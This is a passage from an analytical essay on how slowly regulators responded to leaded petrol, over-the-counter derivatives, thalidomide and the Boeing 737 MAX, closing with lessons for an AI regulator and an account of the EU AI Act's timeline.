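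The two based their case on newer evidence that children were swallowing lead in roadside dirt and dust, rather than on Patterson's work. They thought he was probably right, but they could not convert his findings into a limit on lead in petrol, and they feared losing in court if the industry discredited him. A lobbyist for a maker of lead additives offered Hanson a much better-paid job, and the federal health department opposed the rule.

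The EPA first proposed limits in February 1972, and issued them in late 1973 only after an environmental group sued and a court gave the agency 30 days to decide. EPA (1973) put the cost at less than a tenth of a cent per gallon. Ethyl challenged the rule, three judges struck it down in January 1975, and the full appeals court restored it in March 1976. The industry had warned that the limits would endanger as many as 50 refineries. One small, old refinery closed, purportedly because of them.

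Besides harming health, lead ruins catalytic converters, which carmakers were fitting to new cars from 1975 to meet limits on other pollutants. The EPA had therefore separately ordered the sale of unleaded petrol. Leaded petrol would have declined even without health concerns as drivers scrapped their old cars, but more slowly. EPA (1985) found that 16% of vehicles that needed unleaded petrol were running on leaded, and the agency cut the permitted lead by about 90% from January 1986. Congress banned leaded petrol for road vehicles from 1 January 1996, when it made up about 0.6% of sales, according to EPA (1996). Aircraft, racing cars and farm machines could still use it.

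Poorer countries took longer. In 2002, when the UN Environment Programme (UNEP) began a campaign against leaded petrol, 117 countries still used it, according to UNEP's *Era of leaded petrol over* (2021).

### What the lead did

Nriagu estimates that Americans burned more than 6 million tons of lead in petrol between 1926 and 1985. In a survey from 1976 to 1980, nearly 80% of American children under six had more than 10 micrograms of lead per decilitre of blood, according to *Environmental lead risk in the 21st century* (2025). By 1999 to 2002, that share had fallen by 98%. Children also got less lead from paint and food over those years, but the fall in blood lead closely tracked the fall in petrol lead, and researchers found the same pattern on six continents. Shanghai began its phase-out in 1997, and within a year the share of children above 10 micrograms fell from 57.8% to 25.7%, according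 to *Important steps to improve translation from medical research to health policy*.

Estimates of the total harm are rougher. *Childhood Lead-Exposure Prevention Through Predictive Mapping of At-Risk Housing Nationwide* (2026) cites a calculation by McFarland and colleagues that Americans alive in 2015 had lost about 824 million IQ points to leaded petrol, or around two and a half points each. UNEP credits the worldwide phase-out with preventing more than 1.2 million early deaths and saving $2.45 trillion a year. The dollar figure, which East Coast Radio's *Leaded petrol runs out of gas, century after first warnings* traces to a 2010 study, is much less certain than the blood tests.

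### Why it took so long

The companies' money mattered more when the harm was slow and invisible, because only research could reveal it and they paid for the research. Their wealth does not explain the delay by itself, since they were just as rich in November 1924, when New Jersey shut the Bayway plant within days of the deaths.

Better evidence might not have been enough before 1970, because no federal agency had clear authority to act on it or to require proof of safety. If the law had required a regulator to accept the maker's evidence of safety before sale, Midgley's admission that he had no data would have kept leaded petrol off the market in 1923.

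In the dates below, Clark's letter counts as the moment an authority knew, which is harsh on officials who had a warning but no proof. The federal limits took ten years if we count from 1966, when the Surgeon General told the Senate that low doses might harm children. The city and state bans of the 1920s came much sooner but protected only some Americans, and they did not last. The EPA could not enforce its limits until the courts had upheld them, so enforcement could not have begun before 1976.

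| Stage | Date | Response lag |
|---|---|---|
| Danger existed: leaded petrol went on sale | February 1923 | – |
| An authority knew: Clark warned the Public Health Service | October 1922 | None (4 months before the first sale) |
| A binding rule applied: federal limits took effect | 1976 | 53 years |
| First enforced | 1976 at the earliest | At least 53 years |

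## Over-the-counter derivatives, 1998 to 2010

In May 1998 the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), a small US agency, asked the public whether the fast-growing market in over-the-counter derivatives needed new rules. Unlike the Public Health Service in 1925, the CFTC had at least some legal authority over the product that worried it. The Treasury, the Federal Reserve and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) all objected, and in December 2000 Congress put most of the market outside regulators' authority. Less than eight years later the government had to rescue American International Group (AIG), a giant insurer that had sold such derivatives.

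### How the contracts work

A derivative is a contract whose value depends on something else, such as an interest rate or the price of oil. For example, a company that owes $10 million at an interest rate that changes every six months may fear that rates will rise. It can agree to pay a bank a fixed 6% a year on $10 million, while the bank pays it the market rate on the same amount. This fixes the company's interest costs and transfers the risk of rising rates to the bank. The contract, called a swap, is an "over-the-counter" derivative if the two sides arrange it privately instead of on an exchange. Each side then relies on the other being able to pay, whereas on an exchange a clearing house stands between buyer and seller and pays if one of them fails.

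A credit default swap works like insurance on a loan or bond. The buyer pays a regular fee, and the seller covers the loss if the borrower defaults. Suppose a seller with $1 billion of its own money sells protection on $50 billion of bonds for 0.2% a year. It collects $100 million a year and looks very profitable as long as nobody defaults. If a tenth of the bonds then default and their holders recover 40 cents on the dollar, the seller owes $3 billion, which is three times what it started with and equal to thirty years of fees. Buyers don't have to own the bonds, so any number of people can buy protection on the same ones.

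The usual measure of the market's size is the notional amount, which for the company's swap above is $10 million. The worldwide total was $70 trillion in June 1998, according to *The global OTC derivatives market at end-June 1998* (1998), by the Bank for International Settlements, which central banks own. Much less money was at risk. Replacing every contract at that day's prices would have cost $2.4 trillion, and the dealers' exposure was about half of that after offsetting what they owed one another.

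### Born's questions

In 1993 the CFTC exempted most swaps from its main rules because it understood them to be tailor-made contracts between expert parties, but it kept the power to prosecute fraud and manipulation. Brooksley Born, a lawyer who became the agency's chair in 1996, thought the exemption no longer suited the market. Many contracts had become standardised, and pension funds and school districts had lost money on derivatives. In *Testimony of Brooksley Born, Chairperson, Commodity Futures Trading Commission* (1998), she blamed derivatives for the bankruptcy of Orange County, California, and cited congressional auditors who had counted 360 losses by derivatives users.

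The CFTC's *Over-the-Counter Derivatives* (1998) set out dozens of questions, including whether dealers should have to hold capital, keep records and report their trades. The agency invited arguments for looser rules as well as tighter ones, left every existing exemption in force, and promised that any new restriction would apply only to future contracts.

Other officials had tried to stop her from publishing it. *How the Clinton Team Thwarted Effort to Regulate Derivatives*, by the watchdog group Project On Government Oversight, describes handwritten notes of an April 1998 meeting, taken by an unknown official who may not have recorded people's exact words. According to the notes, Treasury Secretary Robert Rubin told Born that the financial community was "petrified", and that if she asked for public comment, the Treasury would announce that the CFTC had no jurisdiction. Alan Greenspan, the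 Federal Reserve's chairman, worried that the market "could flee to London". On 7 May, the day the CFTC released its questions, Rubin, Greenspan and the SEC's chairman, Arthur Levitt, said they had "grave concerns". A month later they sent Congress a bill to temporarily bar the CFTC from making new rules on swaps.

Their best argument was legal. The law required futures contracts to trade on an exchange unless the CFTC exempted them, and the agency had no power to exempt futures based on certain securities. The SEC objected that Born's questions made sense only if swaps were futures or options. If they were, some existing contracts might be illegal and unenforceable. Summers named credit derivatives among them in *Treasury Deputy Secretary Lawrence H. Summers Testimony Before the Senate Committee*. Officials had good reason to want Congress to settle this, but Congress could have declared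 the existing contracts valid without stopping the CFTC from making rules for new ones.

Summers also told the senators that there was no clear evidence of a need for more regulation, and that its supporters "must bear the burden of demonstrating that need". This was close to the Kehoe rule for leaded petrol and had the same weakness, because the evidence was in private contracts that outsiders could not see. Born's questions were a way of collecting it. Rubin, Greenspan and Levitt proposed that the President's Working Group, a committee of the four agencies' heads, study the market instead. Born pointed out that Rubin had told Congress in March that the group had no budget of its own and saw no need to act on the narrower problem of how dealers sold these contracts.

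### Would the business have moved abroad?

Summers testified in July that business was "beginning to be shifted abroad", citing conversations with people in the market. He mentioned a software company that had reportedly chosen to work in Britain because American regulation seemed unstable. The Treasury Department also cited the swap dealers' trade association, which had an obvious interest in the matter and claimed that much American business had moved offshore after the CFTC raised similar questions in the past.

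Born replied that nobody had shown her any evidence of disruption. A week earlier, officials from the Treasury, the Federal Reserve and the SEC had been unable to give any to a House committee. Born did not believe that a market worth trillions was "so fragile that mere governmental examination of it will cause dislocation". Sarah Rosen, an economic adviser in the White House, had similar doubts about the Treasury's draft testimony. "By this argument, we could never discuss possible regulation of any market," she wrote in an email that Project On Government Oversight quotes.

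The fear that business would move to London had some basis, since a swap needs no factory and London already had the banks and lawyers. Summers reminded the senators that small differences in national rules had shifted financial business before, with consequences that lasted for decades. But people who make this argument, as some now do about AI and China, assume that a country gets rid of a risk when it loses the business. AIG set up its derivatives unit in London (Insurance Journal, 2011), and American taxpayers still had to pay for the rescue. New York would have lost jobs and fees if the business had moved, but the United States would not necessarily have been safer. The threat was therefore at least as much a reason to seek common rules with Britain as a reason to have no rules.

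### From a six-month ban to a permanent one

On the day the CFTC released its questions, Greenspan said on television that nobody would know how vulnerable the market was until something tested it. A test came in September, when Long-Term Capital Management, a hedge fund that had made enormous bets with derivatives and borrowed money, nearly collapsed. The Federal Reserve arranged a $3.6 billion rescue by private firms. In October Congress barred the CFTC from acting for six months.

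Born left the government in June 1999. That November the Working Group recommended excluding many financial derivatives from the CFTC's oversight, and in December 2000 Congress passed the Commodity Futures Modernization Act, which barred both federal agencies and state governments from regulating these derivatives. State insurance regulators, who make insurers hold reserves, could not regulate AIG's credit default swaps even though the swaps closely resembled insurance.

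By June 2008 the notional amount had reached $672.6 trillion, nearly ten times the figure a decade earlier. The Act explains only part of this growth. After it passed, the market grew by about 30% a year, but it had grown almost as fast between 1995 and 1998, after adjusting for exchange rates and changes in reporting. In the two and a half years after Born asked her questions, growth was only about 13% a year. Her opponents could cite this as evidence that legal doubt had held the market back, though Russia's default and the hedge fund's near-collapse also frightened investors in those years. The figures are worldwide, so they cannot show whether any business moved to London.

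### Why the other agencies opposed her

Bankers had easy access to the officials who overruled Born. *Unregulated Derivatives Trading*, by the advocacy group Public Citizen, relays an account of a phone call in which Summers told Born that he had 13 bankers in his office who objected to her plans. Rubin later told investigators that he had not opposed regulating derivatives, but that the financial industry's "very strongly held views" made regulation impossible while he was in office. He had spent most of his career at Goldman Sachs, and after leaving the Treasury he earned more than $115 million at Citigroup.

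Rubin's explanation is more direct evidence of the industry's influence than lobbying totals are, because he was the official who led the opposition. But it also serves his interests by shifting the blame to the banks. Born thought that some of her opponents wanted to keep the big banks happy and that others sincerely believed markets needed no regulation. Greenspan's belief in free markets was well known long before 1998 and did not depend on the banks' money. Bill Clinton, who signed the 2000 Act, said in 2010 that his advisers had been wrong about derivatives and that he had been wrong to listen to them.

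### AIG's collapse

AIG had built up $79 billion of derivatives exposure to mortgage-related securities. It did not have to set aside any capital against these derivatives. The Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission, which Congress set up in 2009 to investigate the crisis, reported that AIG's senior managers did not know the terms of the contracts or the risks in them. AIG had also been able to choose its federal supervisor and picked a weak one, the Office of Thrift Supervision.

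When house prices fell and borrowers stopped paying, AIG could not meet its obligations. The Federal Reserve rescued it in September 2008, within days of the investment bank Lehman Brothers going bankrupt. The Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission found that the government eventually committed more than $180 billion. Officials feared that if AIG defaulted, the banks that had bought its protection would have to write down their assets and might fail.

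They were partly guessing, because nobody had a full record of who owed what to whom. A month before Lehman failed, the Federal Reserve Bank of New York was still trying to find out what exposures Lehman's derivatives had created. Born had asked in 1998 whether dealers should have to report such information.

### Whether derivatives caused the crisis

The commission's majority called the 2000 Act "a key turning point in the march toward the financial crisis". It found that credit default swaps made investors more willing to buy risky mortgage securities, and that derivatives let people place many bets on the same mortgages, which multiplied the losses. Gensler (2010), in *Testimony of Chairman Gary Gensler Before the Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission*, agreed that derivatives "played a central role". Neither source was neutral, since Born sat on the commission and Gensler chaired the CFTC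 when Congress was about to give it more power.

Four of the commissioners dissented. Three of them, Hennessey, Holtz-Eakin and Thomas (2011), argued in *Dissenting Statement* that it was a mistake to blame derivatives as such. They traced the crisis to ten causes, beginning with a surge of cheap credit from abroad, and noted that banks also failed in European countries with stricter regulation than America's. They doubted that Wall Street's influence in Washington was essential to the crisis, since similar firms failed in Iceland and Spain. They also argued that a side bet on mortgages creates no net loss, because one party gains whatever the other loses.

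Wallison (2011), in *Dissenting Statement*, blamed the financial crisis on American housing policy, which he said had encouraged 27 million risky loans. The other dissenters found this explanation insufficient. He called AIG "an outlier", the only company known to have failed because of its credit default swaps. Lehman was also a major derivatives dealer, but the commission found no sign that Lehman's failure to honour its derivatives contracts caused significant losses at any other firm.

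The dissenters argue persuasively that the losses began with mortgages. Millions of people could not repay theirs, and their lenders would have lost heavily even without swaps. The argument that bets cancel out is weaker, because the winner gains nothing if the loser cannot pay. Wallison's point about Lehman is good evidence that officials overestimated how far one failure would spread, but because AIG was rescued, nobody knows what its default would have done. Even if AIG was an outlier, the purpose of requiring reserves is to cover the one firm that would otherwise keep none. Hennessey and colleagues themselves attribute AIG's failure partly to ineffective regulation.

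It is less clear that Born would have prevented that failure. Credit default swaps were still a minor product in 1998, when the Bank for International Settlements had no separate category for credit in its breakdown of the market. The losses she cited came mostly from other kinds of derivatives and from dealers misleading their customers. She had not yet proposed any rules, and even strict ones might have exempted a company as large and expert as AIG. The commission also found that other regulators had ample powers they chose not to use, including the Federal Reserve's power to set mortgage standards. Still, she had asked about capital and reporting, the two gaps that made AIG's position so dangerous.

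### The Dodd-Frank Act

Congress reversed itself in July 2010 with the Dodd-Frank Act, which sent many swaps through clearing houses and onto exchanges or similar platforms. It also required dealers to hold capital and all parties to report their trades, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Dodd-Frank Wall Street Reform and Consumer Protection Act*. There were exceptions for companies that use derivatives only to protect their ordinary business against risk. Dealers also have to put up margin, money held as security. In the earlier example, the seller would have had to hand over money as the bonds lost value, and would probably have run short long before it owed $3 billion.

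The dates below treat December 1994 as the start of the danger. By then several large users had lost heavily, and that month the CFTC took action against an affiliate of the bank Bankers Trust for fraud in selling swaps. The agency knew of individual abuses from the start, but it did not ask until 1998 whether the whole market needed new safeguards. Counting only mortgage swaps like AIG's would move the start several years later and shorten the lag. After July 2010 regulators still had to write most of the detailed rules, so the last two figures are minimums.

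| Stage | Date | Response lag |
|---|---|---|
| Danger existed: users had suffered large losses | December 1994 | – |
| An authority knew: the CFTC asked whether the market needed rules | May 1998 | 3 years 5 months |
| A binding rule applied: the Dodd-Frank Act became law | July 2010 | At least 15 years 7 months |
| First enforced | After July 2010 | More than 15 years 7 months |

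## Approval before sale, from thalidomide to the Boeing 737 MAX

Drug and aviation regulators can block the sale of a new medicine or airliner until they accept the company's evidence that it is safe, a power that the Public Health Service lacked in 1925 and the CFTC lost in 2000. In the early 1960s, American regulators used this power to keep thalidomide, a sedative that damages unborn children, off the market. But aviation regulators approved Boeing's 737 MAX, an airliner with a software flaw that contributed to two crashes that killed 346 people.

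### Thalidomide and the 60-day limit

Congress gave the FDA power over new drugs in 1938, after a liquid medicine called Elixir Sulfanilamide killed more than 100 people. A company had to send the agency evidence that its drug was safe, and could start selling it if the agency didn't object within 60 days. Frances Kelsey, a doctor and pharmacologist who became an FDA reviewer in August 1960, recalled in an FDA oral history that reviewers feared someone would be "asleep at the switch" and let a deadline pass, which she understood had happened once.

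In September 1960, the drug company Merrell applied to sell thalidomide in the United States. The drug was already on sale in dozens of countries, according to the FDA's *Frances Oldham Kelsey*. Kelsey's supervisors at the FDA gave her the application because she was new and they expected a sleeping pill to be easy to review. She found that most of the 30 or so doctors' reports in it were closer to testimonials than scientific studies. A chemist who could read German found mistakes in the company's translations. A pharmacologist noted that animals could swallow large doses without harm, but perhaps only because they absorbed little of the drug.

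Accounts differ on what Kelsey had to prove. Scientific American's *Was Thalidomide Safe?* says she had to show that the drug was unsafe in order to refuse it, and that she had no data. By her own account, she could call the application incomplete as long as she listed its faults, and the company then had to submit something better. The deadline favoured Merrell, but a reviewer who wrote a letter every 60 days could keep the drug off the market without proving it unsafe.

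In early 1961 Kelsey read a letter in the *British Medical Journal* from a doctor whose patients had developed painful tingling in their arms and feet after taking thalidomide for some time. Merrell's representative, Joseph Murray, had also seen the letter but had not mentioned it in several phone calls with her. Kelsey wanted to know what nine months of the drug might do to a fetus if a few months could damage an adult's nerves. Merrell had studied the drug only in late pregnancy. It declined to do another study and offered a warning label instead.

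Murray kept calling. He had hoped to have the drug on sale by Christmas 1960, when sedatives sold best. On 30 November 1961, he phoned to say that the German maker was withdrawing the drug because of a possible link to birth defects. Merrell withdrew its application the following March.

Kelsey had not foreseen what thalidomide would do. She said her objections were theoretical, and the nerve damage worried her more than the risk in pregnancy. Merrell was willing to put warnings about both on the label, so a less stubborn reviewer might well have approved the drug in the summer of 1961. Americans also benefited from waiting while Europeans took it. If every country had waited, there would have been no evidence from Germany, and only a careful trial could have revealed the danger.

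### The tablets Merrell gave away

The 1938 law allowed companies such as Merrell to distribute unapproved drugs for testing, but did not set out how anyone should oversee the tests, as the FDA historian John Swann explains in Smithsonian Magazine's *The Woman Who Stood Between America and a Generation of 'Thalidomide Babies'*. Merrell gave the FDA the names of 30 or 40 doctors who were testing thalidomide. In April 1962, after the agency asked for a complete list, it learned that more than 1,000 doctors had received tablets. Merrell's salesmen had told many of them that approval was close and that they did not need to bother much with records. Some patients did not know they were taking an experimental drug.

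Kelsey recalled that the FDA traced about 17 affected births in the United States. Ten involved tablets from Merrell's trials, and the other mothers had got the drug abroad. She doubted the count was complete because doctors kept poor records and nobody knew how many pregnancies had ended early. In Germany the drug injured more than 2,500 babies, according to WETA's *Frances Oldham Kelsey* (2026). The United States had more than four times as many births a year as West Germany, so if Merrell's product had sold as well in America, it might have affected over 10,000 babies. Even if the FDA missed nine cases out of ten, its refusal to approve the drug prevented most of the harm.

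A bill to strengthen the drug laws had been stuck in Congress for years. In July 1962 the *Washington Post* reported Kelsey's story, and by October the bill was law. Companies now had to prove that a drug was effective as well as safe, and to report problems after approval, as Global Health NOW notes. The FDA had to approve a drug explicitly, so a drug could no longer go on sale because the agency had missed a deadline. Researchers needed patients' consent, with some exceptions. Under rules that followed in 1963, a company had to send the FDA its safety evidence and its plans before testing a drug on people, and to name everyone who would run the tests.

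### Boeing employees who checked for the regulator

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) has to certify the design of every new American airliner. It has never had enough engineers to check everything, so for more than 50 years it has let manufacturers' employees do some of the checking on its behalf. Other countries do the same. These employees know the aircraft better than any official could. The results looked excellent, with one passenger death on American airlines in roughly 90 million flights from 2010 to 2018.

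The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020) is the most detailed account of what went wrong. The committee's Democratic staff wrote it in harsh language, but it draws on some 600,000 pages of records. In 2013 the FAA delegated 28 of the 87 certification tasks for the MAX to Boeing. By November 2016 it had delegated 79 of 91, or 87%. The FAA was supposed to certify new and safety-critical features itself.

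One of those features was the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS). The MAX's engines were larger than those on earlier 737s and mounted in a different position, which made the aircraft less stable in some conditions. The MCAS software corrected this by moving the horizontal stabiliser, a surface on the tail, to push the nose down without a command from the pilots. The aircraft had two sensors that measured the angle between the wing and the oncoming air, but MCAS used only one at a time. If that sensor wrongly indicated that the nose was too high, MCAS pushed the nose down, and could do so again each time the pilots pulled it back up.

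### What the FAA did not know

In November 2012 a Boeing test pilot took more than ten seconds to respond when MCAS activated by mistake in a simulator, and called the result "catastrophic". Federal guidance assumed that pilots would respond within four seconds. At least four of the Boeing employees who acted for the FAA knew about the test. The committee found no evidence that any of them told the agency, and no rule required them to do so.

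Boeing also made MCAS look less important than it was. In June 2013 staff planned to describe it as an addition to an existing system, because calling it new might mean more certification work and more pilot training. One of the FAA's representatives at Boeing agreed. In March 2016 managers approved a redesign that gave MCAS more power to move the tail at low speed. Hours later, Boeing asked the FAA for permission to remove MCAS from the pilots' manual. The FAA officials who agreed did not learn of the redesign until after the first crash.

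Boeing also did not tell the FAA or the airlines that a warning light, meant to alert pilots when the two sensors disagreed, did not work on more than 80% of the fleet. Boeing found the fault in August 2017 and planned to fix it in 2020. It delivered about 200 aircraft with the fault before the first crash.

The high cost of training explains much of this behaviour. Boeing had promised Southwest Airlines a discount of at least $1 million per aircraft if the FAA required simulator training for pilots who already flew the older 737. Southwest had ordered 200 and could buy 191 more, so a simulator requirement could have cost Boeing nearly $400 million. Boeing was also trying to keep up with a new, more efficient aircraft from its European rival, Airbus. In a 2016 internal survey, 39% of the FAA's representatives at Boeing who responded said they had experienced "undue pressure".

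### Two crashes and a slow grounding

On 29 October 2018 a faulty sensor triggered MCAS on Lion Air flight 610 from Jakarta. The pilots countered the software more than 20 times before the aircraft hit the sea, killing all 189 people on board. The same fault had occurred on that aircraft's previous flight, when an off-duty pilot in the cockpit worked out how to cut power to the stabiliser.

On 7 November the FAA issued an emergency directive telling pilots how to handle the problem. It had deleted a reference to MCAS from a draft. By then it had decided that the software needed a permanent redesign. In December its analysts estimated that, without a fix, the MAX could have 15 more fatal crashes over the life of the fleet, killing more than 2,900 people. The FAA let the MAX keep flying. Airlines keep aircraft for decades, so officials could hope that Boeing would finish the new software before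 the next crash.

Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 crashed three months later, on 10 March 2019. MCAS had activated four times in six minutes, and all 157 people on board died.

China grounded the MAX first, on 11 March. The FAA said the same day that it had no data to justify action. By the end of 12 March, Australia, Singapore, Malaysia, Britain, France, Germany and several other countries had grounded the aircraft, but the FAA repeated that evening that it had "no basis" for grounding it. Canada grounded the MAX on the morning of 13 March. The FAA did so at three o'clock that afternoon, after satellite data and a part from the wreckage showed that the two planes had failed in similar ways.

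The FAA had some reason to wait for evidence, since aircraft crash for many reasons and investigators had barely begun. But it had already estimated that there would be 15 more crashes. Once it had certified the MAX, it treated the aircraft as safe until someone proved otherwise, the same standard Kehoe had used to defend leaded petrol. The Chinese regulator had no better data, but it grounded the MAX because a nearly new model had crashed twice.

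An unfinished FAA review from February 2019 found that Boeing's work on MCAS broke none of the agency's rules. The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure reasonably took this as proof that the rules were inadequate. In December 2020, a month after the FAA let the MAX fly again, Congress passed the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act. The act requires manufacturers to tell the FAA about systems that move the flight controls without a pilot's command. It also requires the FAA to approve each manufacturer's employee who acts on the agency's behalf, and managers who interfere with these employees can be fined. Congress kept this delegation because the FAA could not have replaced all the engineers who did the work.

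### Why one regulator held and the other did not

The FDA of 1960 and the FAA of 2016 differed in how they used their power to refuse approval. The FDA was not the stronger agency. Kelsey remembered about a dozen medical officers reviewing new drugs, several of them part-time, and her legal powers were weaker than those of the FAA, which could withhold a certificate.

Kelsey treated Merrell's failure to show that thalidomide was safe in pregnancy as a reason to refuse approval. When the company brought its own researchers to a meeting in September 1961 to press for approval, her question about pregnancy ended their criticism. FAA officials did not ask enough questions about MCAS, partly because Boeing described it as a small change to a familiar system. The MAX was the twelfth version of a 1967 design, and the FAA concentrated on what had changed when it reviewed such aircraft.

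Both agencies depended on the company for most of their technical knowledge. But doctors in other countries were already prescribing thalidomide, so Kelsey could learn about it from a medical journal. Nobody outside Boeing could have published a letter about MCAS before the aircraft flew, and even the pilots did not know it existed. Only the FAA's own engineers could have given it an independent view of the system, and they had handed most of the checking over to Boeing.

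Commercial pressure was strong in both cases. Murray's calls annoyed Kelsey, but Merrell did not control her pay or promotion. Boeing controlled both for the people who checked the MAX. One of them raised concerns in 2016 about faulty sensors and repeated activation, the two problems that later brought down the aircraft. Colleagues dismissed the concerns, and the FAA never heard about them.

Fines did little to balance this. In 2015 Boeing agreed to pay $12 million to settle many earlier FAA cases, and up to $24 million more if it broke the agreement. Its gross profit in 2018 was nearly $20 billion, or $12 million in a little over five hours. Refusing to certify the MAX would have hurt Boeing far more, but the FAA needed to know of a reason to refuse.

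### The cost of waiting

Requiring approval before sale can also kill people by keeping good products from them. If a heart drug would save 10,000 lives a year, six extra months of review would lead to 5,000 deaths. Those patients' families will probably never know that a drug could have helped, but many people have seen photographs of children injured by thalidomide, so a reviewer who wants to avoid blame has a reason to be too cautious.

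In 1973 the economist Sam Peltzman found that the number of new drugs reaching Americans each year had fallen by more than half after the 1962 amendments. He concluded that the amendments had done patients more harm than good. Critics replied that the decline had started before 1962 and had also happened in other countries. Later comparisons with Britain showed that the productivity of drug research fell in both countries but fell more in the United States, which suggests that the amendments were one cause among several.

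Estimates of the deaths are much rougher. In a 1985 article for the Cato Institute, which campaigns for less regulation, Dale Gieringer estimated that the FDA's delays caused 21,000 to 120,000 deaths per decade. He thought that its extra strictness, compared with foreign regulators, prevented only 5,000 to 10,000 casualties. His upper estimate for delay is almost six times the lower one, and the estimate depends heavily on a few important drugs. Those foreign regulators also required approval before sale, so his figures are evidence against slow approval more than against requiring approval.

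A 1992 law let the FDA charge drug companies fees, use the money to hire more reviewers and aim for fixed deadlines. In 2008 Tomas Philipson and colleagues estimated that the resulting faster reviews had saved between 140,000 and 310,000 years of life, while drugs approved in this period and later withdrawn as unsafe had caused the loss of at most 56,000. Much of the earlier delay had come from a shortage of staff, so the FDA could reduce it without accepting weaker proof. The budget of an agency that can refuse approval therefore matters a great deal, because everyone has to wait if the agency is underfunded.

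Certifying an entirely new aircraft is slow and expensive, so manufacturers have an incentive to keep modifying old ones and to play down whatever is new. Strict approval thus encouraged Boeing to present MCAS as a minor addition to the 737 MAX.

### What an AI regulator would need

Anthropic's Dario Amodei has proposed an AI regulator modelled on the FAA. Copying the FAA as it was in 2016 would be a mistake, because frontier AI has most of the conditions that led to the MAX: a few companies hold nearly all the technical knowledge, they are racing each other, and their products are usually modified versions of earlier ones.

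Such a regulator would need the power to refuse a model for lack of evidence, and its silence should never count as approval. It would also need authority over models before release. Merrell gave out free tablets before approval, and an AI company can similarly run a powerful model internally or give it to selected customers. A law that covered only public sales would miss both practices. When a company retrains a model or gives it new tools, someone outside the company should decide whether the change requires new tests. Such a review would have been useful when Boeing redesigned MCAS in 2016.

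Companies should have to give regulators alarming test results without being asked. Under such a rule, the FAA would have learned about the ten-second test years before anyone died. Complying would cost companies little, and a small agency could enforce the rule with heavy penalties and protection for employees who report violations.

Governments employ so few people to test AI that some delegation is probably unavoidable. The evaluators METR has placed inside Anthropic are better protected than Boeing's representatives, since Anthropic does not pay them, but the company can still remove them. A regulator could appoint evaluators itself, pay them from a fee on all developers and require them to report to it directly. It would still need enough experts of its own to notice when a report left something out.

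An AI regulator would also need the power to withdraw a model on suspicion, as China did when it grounded the MAX. Nobody can recall a model once its weights have been downloaded, so the regulator would have to stop a dangerous one before release. Regulators also could not rely on other countries to find problems first, because companies often release a model in many countries at once.

The safety test is the hardest part of drug and aircraft approval to copy for AI. Drug reviewers can ask for a controlled trial, and aircraft engineers can draw on decades of crash investigations, but nobody has an equally trusted way to show that a frontier model is safe. METR's reviewers thought Anthropic was probably right that the risk from its models was low, yet found its evidence far from adequate. A regulator as strict as Kelsey might have refused those models for years, while a lenient one would have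 approved them without adequate evidence. The case for refusal is strongest when a mistake could cause enormous or permanent harm and much weaker for an ordinary chatbot update, so it would make sense to require approval only for models with dangerous capabilities.

### The dates

The dates below treat the danger from thalidomide as starting when Merrell applied to sell the drug in the United States. The FDA first refused the application about a year before anyone told the agency about birth defects. It could do so only because the company had to prove the drug was safe. That requirement did not cover the free tablets Merrell gave out for testing, and no detailed rules on such testing applied until 1963. The Boeing 737 MAX needed approval from the start, but the FAA did not use that requirement against the plane's flaw until 346 people had died.

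| Stage | Thalidomide in the US | Response lag | Boeing 737 MAX | Response lag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Danger existed | September 1960: Merrell applied to sell it | – | May 2017: first passenger flights | – |
| An authority knew | November 1961: the FDA heard of birth defects | 1 year 2 months | November 2018: the FAA decided MCAS needed a redesign | 1 year 6 months |
| A binding rule applied | 1938: new drugs needed evidence of safety | None (22 years before) | Long before 2017: new designs needed certification | None |
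| First enforced | November 1960: the FDA first refused the application | 2 months | March 2019: the FAA grounded the aircraft | 1 year 10 months |

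## The European Union's AI Act

A company can release a frontier model in the European Union without a regulator's approval. Under the AI Act, the world's first broad AI law, the company has to assess and reduce the model's risks itself. The European Commission can check the company's work, fine it or order the model off the market. The Commission proposed the Act in April 2021, nineteen months before OpenAI released ChatGPT, and could not enforce the rules for frontier models until August 2026.

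### From proposal to enforcement

The last column names one of the strongest models that customers could use at each date, though people would dispute the exact ranking.

| Date | Step | A leading model of the time |
|---|---|---|
| April 2021 | The Commission proposes the Act | GPT-3 (OpenAI) |
| November 2022 | OpenAI releases ChatGPT | GPT-3.5 (OpenAI) |
| December 2023 | The European Parliament and national governments agree on rules for general-purpose models | GPT-4 (OpenAI) |
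| August 2024 | The Act enters into force | Claude 3.5 Sonnet (Anthropic) |
| August 2025 | Duties begin for makers of general-purpose models | o3 (OpenAI) |
| August 2026 | The Commission can enforce those duties | Claude Fable 5 (Anthropic) |

The first draft of the Act regulated AI by its use. It banned a few practices, such as social scoring, and set strict rules for "high-risk" uses, such as software that marks exams or sorts job applications. A model that can sort applications, write poetry and look for security flaws in a bank's network did not fit this scheme. Lawmakers added rules for general-purpose models after generative AI spread, according to the legal commentary *Regulation 2024/1689 of the Eur. Parl. and Council of June 13, 2024*.

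The addition was contested until the end of the negotiations. In November 2023, France, Germany and Italy still wanted the makers of these models to regulate themselves through codes of conduct. France and Germany each had a promising young developer, Mistral and Aleph Alpha respectively. In a compromise that December, lawmakers wrote the main duties into the Act and left the details to a code of practice.

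From August 2025 to August 2026 the duties were law, but the European Commission had no power to enforce them. In its *General FAQ*, the Commission promised to treat companies that signed the code as acting in good faith even if they had not yet done everything in it. Mätzler, whose firm represents model makers in Europe, calls the supervision of that period "very cooperative" in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*.

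In the spring of 2026, the Commission wanted access to Claude Mythos, an Anthropic model with unusual hacking ability, but did not yet have the power to require it. A Commission spokesman said it would ensure access, if needed, once its powers began in August, according to IAPP's *OpenAI grants European Commission access to new model* (2026). OpenAI had meanwhile volunteered access to one of its new models.

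Models already on the market in August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply. OpenAI released GPT-5 five days after the duties began, so it had to comply at once, while the weaker o3 got two more years.

### How the Act picks out the riskiest models

The strictest rules apply to models with "systemic risk", which roughly means they are capable enough to cause large-scale harm. Lawmakers wanted a test that companies could apply before anyone knew what a model could do, so they used the amount of computing used to train it. The Act presumes that a model has systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations, the basic sums that computer chips perform.

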